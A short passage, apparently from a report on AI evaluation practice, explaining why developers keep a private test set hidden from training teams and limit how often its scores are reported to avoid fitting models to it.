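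It would still be reckless to find a dangerous behaviour early and leave it uncorrected until the final test, and OpenAI uses evaluation findings to guide training. A developer can keep two sets of tests, one to guide training and another that the training team never sees. The Forum reports that most frontier developers already have separate assessment and development teams, which makes this easier to arrange. The assessment team also has to limit how often it reports scores from the private set, because a training team that receives a score after every change can gradually fit the model to the private questions without ever seeing them.
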